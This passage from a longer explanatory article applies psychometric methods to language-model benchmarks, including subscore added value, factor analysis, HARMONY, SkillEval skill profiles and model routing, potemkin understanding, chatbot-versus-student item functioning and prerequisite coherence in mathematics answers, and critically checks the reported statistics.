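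- Estimated from her mathematics score: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1
- Estimated from her total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The 0.85 is the reliability of the mathematics score. It moves Mary's estimated score 15% of the way back to the average, because a very low score is usually partly bad luck. The second estimate subtracts 0.31 mathematics points for every point her total is below the average.

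Haberman's measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It is 0 for an estimate no better than giving every candidate the average, and 1 for a perfect estimate. For a subscore it equals the reliability. For the total, it equals the total's reliability multiplied by the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The results for Mary's exam are:

| Estimate based on | Reading | Mathematics | Social studies | Science |
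|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscore | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore is a better guide to a candidate's ability in its subject than the total score. In science, the total is the better guide, even though three quarters of the questions in it are on other subjects. The best estimate combines the subscore and the total, which gives Mary 14.4 in mathematics.

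The gap can be much wider. Sinharay and colleagues describe a school reading test with 55 questions on the meaning of words and 18 on comprehension. The comprehension subscore has a reliability of only 0.59, while the total has a reliability of 0.87. The squared correlation between true comprehension and the true total is 0.90, so the total's accuracy as an estimate of true comprehension is 0.87 × 0.90 = 0.78. A subscore can also be more accurate than the total, but close results such as 0.71 against 0.72 for reading may be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method does not account for sampling variability.

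Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied the criterion to real tests and simulated data. According to the summary by Sinharay and colleagues, 16 of the 25 real tests had no subscore with added value. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and only some of their subscores met the criterion. In the simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions and a noise-corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to have added value. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, list twelve subscores from a medical exam and a public health exam, and four of them meet the criterion.

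Sinharay and colleagues also show what happens when teachers act on short subscores. They split the mathematics and science questions of the teaching exam into three sets of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. On the first set, 6,035 candidates scored in about the lowest quarter for science and would probably have received extra lessons. On the second set, 34% of them scored above that level, and on the third set 49% did. Another 373 candidates looked weak in mathematics and strong in science on the first set, but only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics on either of the other sets.

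A cognitive diagnosis model does not avoid this problem. Sinharay and colleagues argue that anyone who uses one should show that its scores have added value over simple subscores and over the scores from a simpler model. In 2011 they knew of few demonstrations that such diagnoses were reliable and valid.

### Scores that rise together

Evaluators of language models can often fix a shortage of questions by writing more. Finding skills that differ enough is harder, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest.

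Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations between test scores. If one factor explains most of the variation, the test-takers differ mainly in a general ability, and a total score will capture most of the differences between them.

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of more than 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to 28,632 questions from six benchmarks, which cover school science, arithmetic word problems, common sense, academic knowledge, popular misconceptions and the meaning of pronouns. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory, then ran a factor analysis on the six abilities. A single factor explained 79.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.94 with the average score.

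The 79% figure describes differences between models in six broad abilities, each averaged over many questions, so it doesn't mean that a total score predicts 79% of a model's individual answers. The share of variation that the general factor explains also differs between benchmarks. This share is the square of the loading, which is the correlation between an ability and the factor. The loading is 0.966 for WinoGrande, the pronoun benchmark, and 0.771 for GSM8K, the word problems, so the factor explains 93% of the variation in the first ability but only 59% in the second. A separate mathematics score could therefore add information that the total score lacks.

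Kipnis and colleagues used the overlap to shorten the benchmarks to a total of 858 questions. They could reconstruct a model's score on HellaSwag, one of the common-sense benchmarks, from 93 questions with a typical error of 1.5 points. When they also used the model's answers on the other five shortened benchmarks, the error fell to 1.0 point. Similarly, the best estimate of a subscore on Mary's exam also used the rest of the test.

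Newer analyses also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. But it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic knowledge that was not among the five.

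Other analyses find more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) studied 29 models and found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension and reasoning still overlap, with a correlation of 0.51, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). That paper also describes an analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in which a general factor explained 66% of the variation and a second factor covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

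*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reanalysed the metabench data question by question and found three factors, which it labels quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. This conflicts less with the single factor of Kipnis and colleagues than it seems to, because the paper used varimax, which rotates the factors so that each question depends mainly on one of them. Varimax works well for finding groups of related questions, but it tends to divide a general factor among the others, which makes it a poor test of whether a general ability exists.

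The choice of models affects all these percentages. A sample that ranges from tiny models to the largest will show a strong general factor, because the large ones score higher on nearly everything, but a sample of ten leading models might not. Many models on the leaderboard are also modified copies of one another, which Kipnis and colleagues compare to giving a test to several batches of clones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which psychometricians designed these methods.

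A very strong general factor does not rule out large gaps in what models can do, because factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers and so cannot detect a weakness they all share. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 models that accept images on 20 subtests from a set of psychological tests for people. Models that did well on some subtests tended to do well on the others (internal consistency was 0.94 out of 1), so the total score is enough to rank them. But the total hides weaknesses that the subscores reveal. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 100% on remembering pairs of pictures and numbers, but no more than 13% on any of three subtests that involve recognising incomplete or obscured images. University students scored between 55% and 77% on those three.

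### Does the average represent its parts?

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, HARMONY, for how well a benchmark's average represents a model's performance on the different kinds of question in it. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Sort the questions into k groups, putting questions together if the model's predicted probabilities for the answers are similar.
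2. Find the accuracy aᵢ in each group and the group's share of the questions, wᵢ. Call the overall accuracy μ.
3. Multiply each group's share by exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), which is 1 for a group with exactly average accuracy and smaller for the others. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and call them pᵢ. The number b grows with the typical spread of the group accuracies.
4. Compute H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k.

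The result is 1 if every pᵢ is equal and close to 0 if one group dominates. Some invented cases with three groups show how it behaves:

| Share of questions | Accuracy in each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60%, 60%, 60% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 65%, 60%, 55% | 0.98 |
| Equal | 90%, 60%, 30% | 0.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.58 |

In the third case, the average of 60% hides a serious weakness, but HARMONY is as high as in the second because b grows with the differences. In the last case, the average matches every group's accuracy, but HARMONY is low because the groups differ in size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend HARMONY to capture how performance is distributed across groups rather than how much it varies, and they say it depends partly on group sizes. For diagnosis, though, the amount of variation matters most, and the group accuracies show it directly.

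Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions that were very similar to others to balance the benchmarks better. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. Part of this difference may arise because they removed more questions from benchmarks with lower HARMONY, though they also examined how sensitive the results were to the amount removed. The experiment shows that an average can depend heavily on the mix of questions, but it doesn't test whether the separate accuracies predict how a model will do on new questions.

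### SkillEval

The most thorough test of prediction comes from SkillEval, Arda and colleagues' system for estimating 100 skills with neural cognitive diagnosis. It uses about 36 million answers by 3,811 models to 9,523 questions. The questions come from five benchmarks: MATH, BBH (logic and language puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions, such as a word limit). The researchers used 7,618 questions to estimate the profiles and held back 1,905 to test them.

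SkillEval's profiles are very stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between training runs. For multidimensional item response theory, the correlation rose only to between 0.10 and 0.43, even after the researchers rotated the results of one run to match another as closely as possible. But every SkillEval run used the same answers and the same Q-matrix, so its high correlation shows that the calculation is repeatable. It does not show whether a model would get the same profile from different questions.

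The researchers also compared each model's mastery of each skill with its accuracy on the held-back questions for that skill. The correlation within each model averaged 0.73. But some skills are harder than others for nearly every model, so giving all the models the same average profile could also produce a positive correlation.

Arda and colleagues therefore added stricter controls for each skill. Suppose two models have the same overall accuracy, but the first has a higher estimated mastery of probability. If the profile adds information, the first model should usually do better on new probability questions. To test this across all the models, the researchers used overall accuracy to predict both mastery of each skill and accuracy on its held-back questions. They then subtracted the predictions and calculated the correlation between what was left. They averaged the result over the 41 skills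 with at least ten held-back questions, then repeated the test with more detailed scores in place of overall accuracy.

| Scores removed first | Remaining correlation | With shuffled skill labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | |

The last column shows the correlation after the researchers shuffled the skill labels of the held-back questions within each benchmark. A skill with twelve questions from MATH and three from GPQA still had twelve and three, but they were now random questions from those benchmarks. The correlation fell only from 0.35 to 0.22. A model that is better at mathematics than its total suggests will tend to do well on any set of MATH questions, whatever their labels. Much of the 0.35 therefore seems to reflect strength on whole benchmarks rather than on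 the named skills.

After the second control removes these differences between benchmarks, a correlation of 0.135 remains. It is small but probably real, because shuffling the labels brings it to about zero. Mastery therefore explains about 2% (0.135 squared) of the differences in accuracy that the benchmark scores leave unexplained. Some skills have only ten or so held-back questions, so luck accounts for part of those differences and no profile could explain all of them.

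The third control uses the subtasks that some of the benchmarks already have. BBH, for example, has one subtask on judging causes and another, "web of lies", on working out who is telling the truth from a chain of accusations. After the researchers removed accuracy on the 38 subtasks, almost nothing remained. The skills may still be real, since many probably overlap with a subtask. But an evaluator could get nearly the same information by counting right answers in each subtask, without a Q-matrix or a neural network. By the standard of Sinharay and colleagues, these profiles add value over the total score but hardly any over simple subscores.

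A comparison with ordinary item response theory supports this. On a test where the methods had already seen every question, though not every model's answer to it, item response theory with one ability per model had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for SkillEval with 100 skills. The simpler method could estimate each question's difficulty from the answers, while SkillEval has to infer it from the text, and the better difficulty estimates evidently helped more than a skill profile for each model.

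The profiles can still help describe how a model changes. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. Estimated mastery rose by more than 0.01 on 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 on 36, so an average over all skills would hide most of the change. After a correction for testing 100 skills at once, 14 differences were statistically significant, and 11 of those were gains, mostly in following instructions. IFEval scores alone would probably have shown the main effect.

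### Choosing a model for each question

If skill profiles capture real differences between models, they should help choose a model for each question. For each of the 1,905 held-back questions, SkillEval picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success from all 3,811 models. The chosen models got 65.7% right, compared with 61.6% for calme-3.2-instruct-78b, the best single model on the training questions. A simpler method, which picks the model that did best on the ten most similar training questions, got 62.1%.

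The gain varies across the benchmarks. A different model came first on the single ability scale of item response theory, and the table includes that model too.

| | Questions | Best on training questions | Best on ability scale | SkillEval's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| BBH | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| GPQA | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| MuSR | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
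| IFEval | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| All | 1,905 | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.7% |

SkillEval got 78 more questions right than the best single model did, and 44 of those were in MATH. But the model at the top of the ability scale did almost as well in MATH as the models SkillEval chose. The results in the table imply that using that model for MATH and GPQA, and the best single model for the remaining benchmarks, would get 64.1% of questions right. This rule would achieve about three fifths of SkillEval's gain with two models and no skills. The estimate is slightly too high, because it uses the test results to decide which model goes with which benchmark. Even so, most of the gain seems to come from differences between whole benchmarks.

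SkillEval can also save computation. In another test, it picked the model that needed the least computation among those whose predicted chance of success was above a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it matched the accuracy of the best single model using a quarter of the computation.

The system depends on having seen similar questions. Arda and colleagues retrained it on only MATH, BBH and GPQA, then used it to choose models for MuSR and IFEval. On MuSR it got 47.0% right, about the same as the best single model. On IFEval it got 41.0%, worse than picking models at random (43.7%) and far below the best single model (73.1%), partly because 14 of the skills in IFEval were absent from the training questions. But these skills affect only 23% of the IFEval questions, so the system must also have failed on many questions whose skills it had seen. An estimate for a named skill may therefore not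 carry over to a new kind of test, even when the label is the same.

### Choosing questions for a new model

Computerised adaptive testing shortens a test by choosing each question in the light of the previous answers. To try it, Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval on 3,048 models and then profiled 200 others. Each new model started with the average profile. The program then repeated three steps:

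1. For every unused question, predict the probability p that the model will answer correctly.
2. Ask the question with the highest value of p(1 − p) × the number of skills it requires.
3. Update the profile, including skills that tend to go together with those in the question.

The rule favours questions with an uncertain result. A question that tests two skills scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.50 if the chance of success is 50%, and 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18 if it is 90%.

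The researchers used the profiles to predict each model's score on the five benchmarks. The table shows the average error in percentage points and how well the profile agreed with one estimated from all 7,618 training questions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Questions asked | Error, random | Error, adaptive | Agreement, random | Agreement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
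| 20 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Twenty chosen questions predict benchmark scores as well as 100 random ones. The skill profile needs far more questions, since even 500 chosen ones give an agreement of only 0.66. A short adaptive test is therefore better suited to estimating a few broad scores than to diagnosis. With 500 random questions, counting right answers in each benchmark gives an error of 5.2 points, nearly as low as the profile's 4.9.

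The same experiment shows that an individual profile adds little to predictions of which questions a model will get right. Before a new model had answered any questions, SkillEval gave it the average profile and predicted its results with an AUC of 0.68. With the model's answers to all 7,618 questions, the AUC was 0.69. This AUC measures how well SkillEval ranks the questions for a single model, and learning that the model is strong or weak overall does little to change that ranking. Nearly all the predictive accuracy came from knowing which questions are hard for models in general. The same may be true of the mathematical profiles by Zhang, Gong and colleagues.

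### Do small models beat the strongest on 38% of questions?

Arda and colleagues give another argument for detailed profiles. On 723 of the 1,905 held-out questions (38%), the best single model, which has 78 billion parameters, was wrong while at least one model with 13 billion or fewer was right. They use these cases to illustrate why choosing a model for each question can help. With so many models, luck alone could produce this number, so it doesn't show that small models have many special strengths.

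Suppose a question has four options and a small model guesses, with a 25% chance of being right. All of N independent guessers are wrong with probability 0.75^N, so at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.75^N:

| Guessing models | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 16 | 99% |

The paper doesn't say how many of the 3,811 models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, but if 16 models guessed independently on a four-option question that the strongest model fails, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one got it right. Related models often make the same mistakes, so hundreds of them may amount to far fewer independent guesses. A tempting wrong option also lowers each model's chance of guessing right. If that chance were only 5%, it would take 90 independent models to reach 99%.

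MATH has no answer options to guess from, but a weak model can still occasionally solve a problem. If 300 independent models each had a 1% chance of solving a given problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

The strongest model failed 732 questions, or 38.4%. On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval, at least one small model correctly answered each of the 567 questions the strongest model failed. On MATH, at least one small model was right on 156 of the 165 it failed. The 38% is therefore almost exactly the strongest model's error rate, and would probably have been much the same if the small models had no special strengths.

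To show that a small model has a real strength, an evaluator has to pick the model before seeing the test answers and then check that it wins on new questions of the same kind. SkillEval tests this by choosing a model for each question, which raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, not 38. Luck also inflates the results if several models may try each question. Arda and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of ten models answered it correctly. By that measure, SkillEval's choices solved 87.5% of the questions, and using the ten models at the top of the single ability scale for every question solved 85.9%.

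## Comparing models with human learners

A right answer to ½ + ⅓ is good evidence that a pupil can add fractions, because pupils go wrong with fractions in only a few ways. Suppose every pupil follows one of three rules. The correct rule gives 5/6. Adding the numerators and denominators separately gives 2/5, and adding the numerators but keeping the larger denominator gives 2/3. One right answer then rules out both wrong rules. A language model, however, might also reach 5/6 by recalling this sum from its training text, and still get 3/7 + 2/11 wrong.

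Anyone who diagnoses a model with a test written for people assumes that the model fails only in ways that people do. Skill profiles also depend on this assumption, because the skills in a Q-matrix usually come from an analysis of how people solve the items.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the assumption formally. An interpretation of a concept, f, is a function that labels every relevant definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, for which the following is true:

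If f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In the fractions example, ½ + ⅓ is a keystone by itself. Keystones also work for language models if every interpretation found in models is also found in people. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation is not f\*. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades made to look like solid buildings.

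The researchers looked for such cases by using definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models defined the concepts correctly in 94.2% of 224 attempts. They then had to apply the concepts by judging whether an example fitted, writing an example that met certain conditions, or editing one. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to produce rhyming words when completing a poem, and then identified that its words did not rhyme.

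The potemkin rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong when the model has defined the concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for judging so that random guessing between yes and no would give a rate of 1, which means the models misjudged about 28% of the examples.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The researchers tested no people, but they reply that the tasks are not too hard and give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The post's author expects that people would make fewer errors than the models but wants to see the comparison. That comparison would matter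 most for the biases, because the answer key for judging those examples consists of experts' opinions about 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree with some of those opinions.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried longer keystones, which combined a concept's definition with several correct judgements of examples. These predicted success on later questions only slightly better. But a concept counted as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, which a model with 95% accuracy would do only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The paper's formal definition is equally strict because it counts any wrong answer as a misinterpretation, whereas cognitive diagnosis models allow for some wrong answers from a test-taker who has the skill.

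Two more experiments tested whether the models were consistent. In the first, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. In the second, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had already answered correctly, answered them, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases overall and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. However, some mismatches could come from slips, or from answers that were meant to be wrong but turned out right. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less in the first experiment but did no better in the second, which the LessWrong post describes as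 puzzling.

The paper gives good evidence that models from 2024 often couldn't use concepts they could define. But it reports no human results, so it can't show that a correct definition is weaker evidence that a model can use a concept than that a student can.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Researchers can also compare people and models by which questions are difficult for each. The Likeness score used averages for 20 categories, but comparing individual questions is more informative.

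Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used 549 multiple-choice questions on reading, history and economics from the American national school assessment and 504 reading questions for learners of English. They measured the probability that each of 18 open models gave to the correct option, averaged over four orders of the options, and correlated it with the share of people who had answered correctly. The correlation was highest for the lower-intermediate reading questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Correlations were mostly weaker on the other questions, and larger models did not clearly resemble people more. On some history questions for fourth-graders, some models had a negative correlation, meaning they tended to give the correct option more probability on questions that children found harder.

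How easy a question is for people is thus only a rough guide to how easy it is for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) also cites a finding that ten models consistently underestimated how difficult 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam were for people.

Psychometricians use differential item functioning to identify which items work differently between groups, which a low correlation doesn't reveal. An item functions differently if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success depending on their group. A wordy mathematics problem, for example, may be harder for pupils who are still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. A difference in average scores is not enough to show differential item functioning, because one group may be more able.

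In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues treated chatbots as one group and students as the other. They used a 22-item school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40 mathematical items of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times. The researchers analysed the results with two standard methods.

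The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by their score on the other items and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that 60% of the students and 80% of the chatbots in one band pass an item. The students' odds of passing are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the chatbots' are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds ratio is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The method combines the ratios from all the bands, and a result of 1 means no difference. The second method, logistic regression, fits this equation to each item:

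log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, R is the score on the other items, and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, chatbots and students with the same R are equally likely to answer the item correctly. A nonzero β₃ means the chatbots' advantage or disadvantage changes with ability.

Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 exam items. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 exam items, including all 20 that logistic regression flagged, but gave the opposite direction for each of those 20. On chemistry item 6, for instance, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were right, although the chatbots did slightly better on the test as a whole. Logistic regression indicates a chatbot disadvantage on this item, and Mantel–Haenszel indicates an advantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues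 attribute the disagreement partly to noise in the Mantel–Haenszel results, but disagreement on all 20 items looks more like a reversed sign, and the logistic regression results match the raw percentages.

As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random students 50 times. Logistic regression then flagged no exam items, and the three chemistry items it flagged most often were poor ones, on which good students did hardly better than weak ones. This is reassuring, but the check used different students, while the chatbot data come from repeated runs of six systems. If one chatbot always misreads a diagram, it contributes 20 nearly identical wrong answers, so the statistics overstate the amount of evidence about chatbots in general.

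Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items. Chatbots had done better on items that require applying a rule and had avoided a common misconception, that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They had done worse on items with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The experts knew in advance which group each item favoured, and they did not examine unflagged items for comparison. The way the chatbots took the test may also have contributed to the differences, since they received the whole test as one PDF and had to return a list of final answers. Still, the items with diagrams show how a test written for students can mislead when it is given to chatbots. A student who fails an item about dissolved particles probably has a gap in their knowledge of chemistry, but a chatbot may fail it because it can't read the picture.

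### Prerequisites and knowledge states

Knowledge space theory predicts which combinations of successes and failures should not occur, a stronger claim than saying that some questions are harder than others.

The theory starts with a set of concepts and a prerequisite relation, written a ≤ b when a learner needs a before b. A learner's knowledge state, K, is the set of concepts they have mastered. It must be closed under prerequisites, so if b is in K and a ≤ b, then a is also in K. Suppose the concepts are addition, subtraction and multiplication, with addition as a prerequisite for the other two. Of the eight possible combinations, only five are valid states: none, addition alone, addition and subtraction, addition and multiplication, and all three. *Mathematical Foundations*, an online introduction to the theory, adds that the states form a knowledge space only if combining any two of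 them gives another valid state. In this example, combining the addition and subtraction state with the addition and multiplication state gives the state with all three concepts.

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested whether language models respect such prerequisites. They took questions and records of real pupils' answers from XES3G5M, a data set from a Chinese company that runs online mathematics lessons. After they removed duplicates and questions with pictures, they had 4,118 questions and the answers of 18,066 pupils. Eight models answered the questions in English translation and could reason step by step.

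The prerequisites come from the New York State standards for school mathematics, which list 480 concepts and the dependencies among them. GPT-4.1-mini picked the concepts that each question requires, usually just one. Cui and colleagues then counted one question as a prerequisite of another only if every concept in the first is a prerequisite of some concept in the second. On average, a question has 16.4 prerequisite questions.

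Their main measure is the prerequisite satisfaction ratio. For each question that a learner answers correctly, it is the share of its prerequisite questions that the learner also answers correctly:

ratio = |Pre(q) ∩ K| / |Pre(q)|

Pre(q) is the set of prerequisites of question q, and K is now the set of questions the learner got right. If q has 16 prerequisites and the learner got 12 right, the ratio is 0.75. Knowledge space theory requires a ratio of 1, apart from slips and lucky guesses.

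| | Accuracy | Average ratio | Right answers with all prerequisites right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 0.35 | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 0.62 | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 0.75 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 0.82 | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 0.82 | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 0.85 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 0.83 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 0.93 | 48.2% |
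| Pupils | 79.6% | 0.94 | 72.7% |

The pupils answered fewer questions correctly than four of the models did, but they had all the prerequisite knowledge for 72.7% of their correct answers. The figure for Qwen3-80B was only 48.2%, despite its much higher accuracy. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented and that high accuracy hides this.

### What scattered errors would look like

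Getting all of 16 questions right is hard even for a very accurate model. If Qwen3-80B's errors were unrelated to prerequisites, its accuracy of 92.5% would give it a 28% chance (0.925^16.4) of getting all 16.4 prerequisites right. It actually did so for 48.2% of its right answers, so its successes seem to be related to the prerequisites to some extent.

However, 28% is the lowest figure that scattered errors could produce, because some questions have many more prerequisites than others. If half the questions had 2 prerequisites and the other half had 30.8, the average would still be 16.4, but scattered errors would give (0.925² + 0.925^30.8)/2 = 47%. The paper doesn't report how the number of prerequisites varies, so the 48.2% doesn't prove that the errors are structured.

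Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions whose concept labels they had checked by hand. These questions have 7.69 prerequisites on average. The third column shows the minimum for scattered errors, calculated in the same way.

| | Accuracy | Minimum from scattered errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.7% | 8% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 26% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.9% | 28% | 21.5% |
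| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 55% | 55.7% |
| Pupils | 79.6% | 17% | 81.6% |

The minimum is approximate because the accuracies the paper lists for the checked questions are almost identical to those for the full set, and may be the same figures. The three most accurate models in the table are close to the minimum or below it. GPT-4.1-mini could fall below it if a few questions it failed are prerequisites of many others. Only Llama-3.1-70B and the pupils are far above it.

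A better test would compare each learner's accuracy on prerequisites after a right answer and after a wrong one. If a model gets 92% of the prerequisites right in both cases, its success on the advanced question is unrelated to them. Cui and colleagues calculated the ratio only for right answers, so the nearest substitute is to compare it with overall accuracy. When the researchers pooled all the prerequisites, the ratios of the four most accurate models were within 1.5 points of their overall accuracy. The pupils' ratio was 93.6%, 14 points above their overall accuracy. This supports the claim that pupils differ from models, provided that the figures for both measure the same kind of thing.

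### How the pupils' knowledge states were formed

In *XES3G5M*, Liu, Liu and colleagues report that the pupils gave 5,549,635 answers, or about 307 each, to a collection of 7,652 questions. A typical pupil therefore attempted at most about 4% of the collection, while each model answered every question in the test. If Cui and colleagues had counted unattempted questions as wrong, the pupils' ratio could hardly have been 0.94. They must have left out unattempted prerequisites or merged the answers of many pupils, but they don't say which.

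The comparison favours the pupils whether the researchers scored them individually or merged their results. A pupil with 79.6% accuracy who attempted only two of a question's prerequisites would have a 63% chance of getting both right, even if the errors were scattered at random. Merging pupils would hide individual mistakes, because a question could count as mastered even if 30% of pupils got it wrong.

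The distribution of the ratios suggests that the answers of several pupils were merged. For 23.7% of the questions, the pupils' ratio was at least 0.8 but less than 1, which is impossible for one pupil with fewer than five attempted prerequisites. Almost no ratios were below 0.2, although a pupil with only one or two attempted prerequisites would often have a ratio that low. If the merged pupils had "mastered" 94% of the questions, in line with their pooled ratio, and their gaps were scattered, at least 36% of their right answers would have every prerequisite in place (0.94^16.4), compared with 2% for a single learner who had mastered 79.6%. Merging could therefore explain a large part of the pupils' lead. To make the comparison fair, researchers could merge the answers of several models or repeated runs in the same way, or compare each pupil with each model on only the questions that the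 pupil attempted.

The pupils were also learning during the study, whereas the models got no lessons between questions. The pupils were third-graders, and nearly all of them answered questions in class and for homework over more than a year. Teachers normally set advanced questions after teaching the basics, so the order of the lessons may explain part of the order in the pupils' answers.

### Labels and translation

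GPT-4.1-mini's concept labels are another source of error. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that 317 (79.3%) were labelled correctly. On 325 sample questions from the New York standards whose correct concept is known, the model chose the right concept for 192, chose a wrong one for 74 and found none for 59. To answer one question in the pupils' data, a child must work out how many trees fit along a 24-metre road if they are planted every 4 metres with none at either end. GPT-4.1-mini labelled this question as measuring an object by laying copies of a shorter one end to end, but a child who can do that may still answer six instead of the correct five. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the pupils and Qwen3-80B, because they create false prerequisites for both, and the gap was about as large on the checked questions (26 points) as on all questions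 (25 points).

Translation is a more serious worry because it affected only the models. *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2024) describes an earlier machine translation of the same data set that dropped the blanks from fill-in questions. Cui and colleagues used a different translation, which may not have this fault, but three quarters of their questions are fill-in questions. Even a sound translation can change how hard a question is. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested school mathematics problems in ten languages besides English and found that, after allowing for differences in ability, an average of 48.3% of them worked differently for models than the English versions did.

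Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one in six of these primary-school questions, which seems too many for a model from 2026 if all the failures were mathematical. Unclear translations, missing context or errors in matching its answers to the key could explain some of them. A few faulty basic questions would be enough to make the model appear to lack the prerequisites for many advanced ones.

### Solved examples and overlapping knowledge

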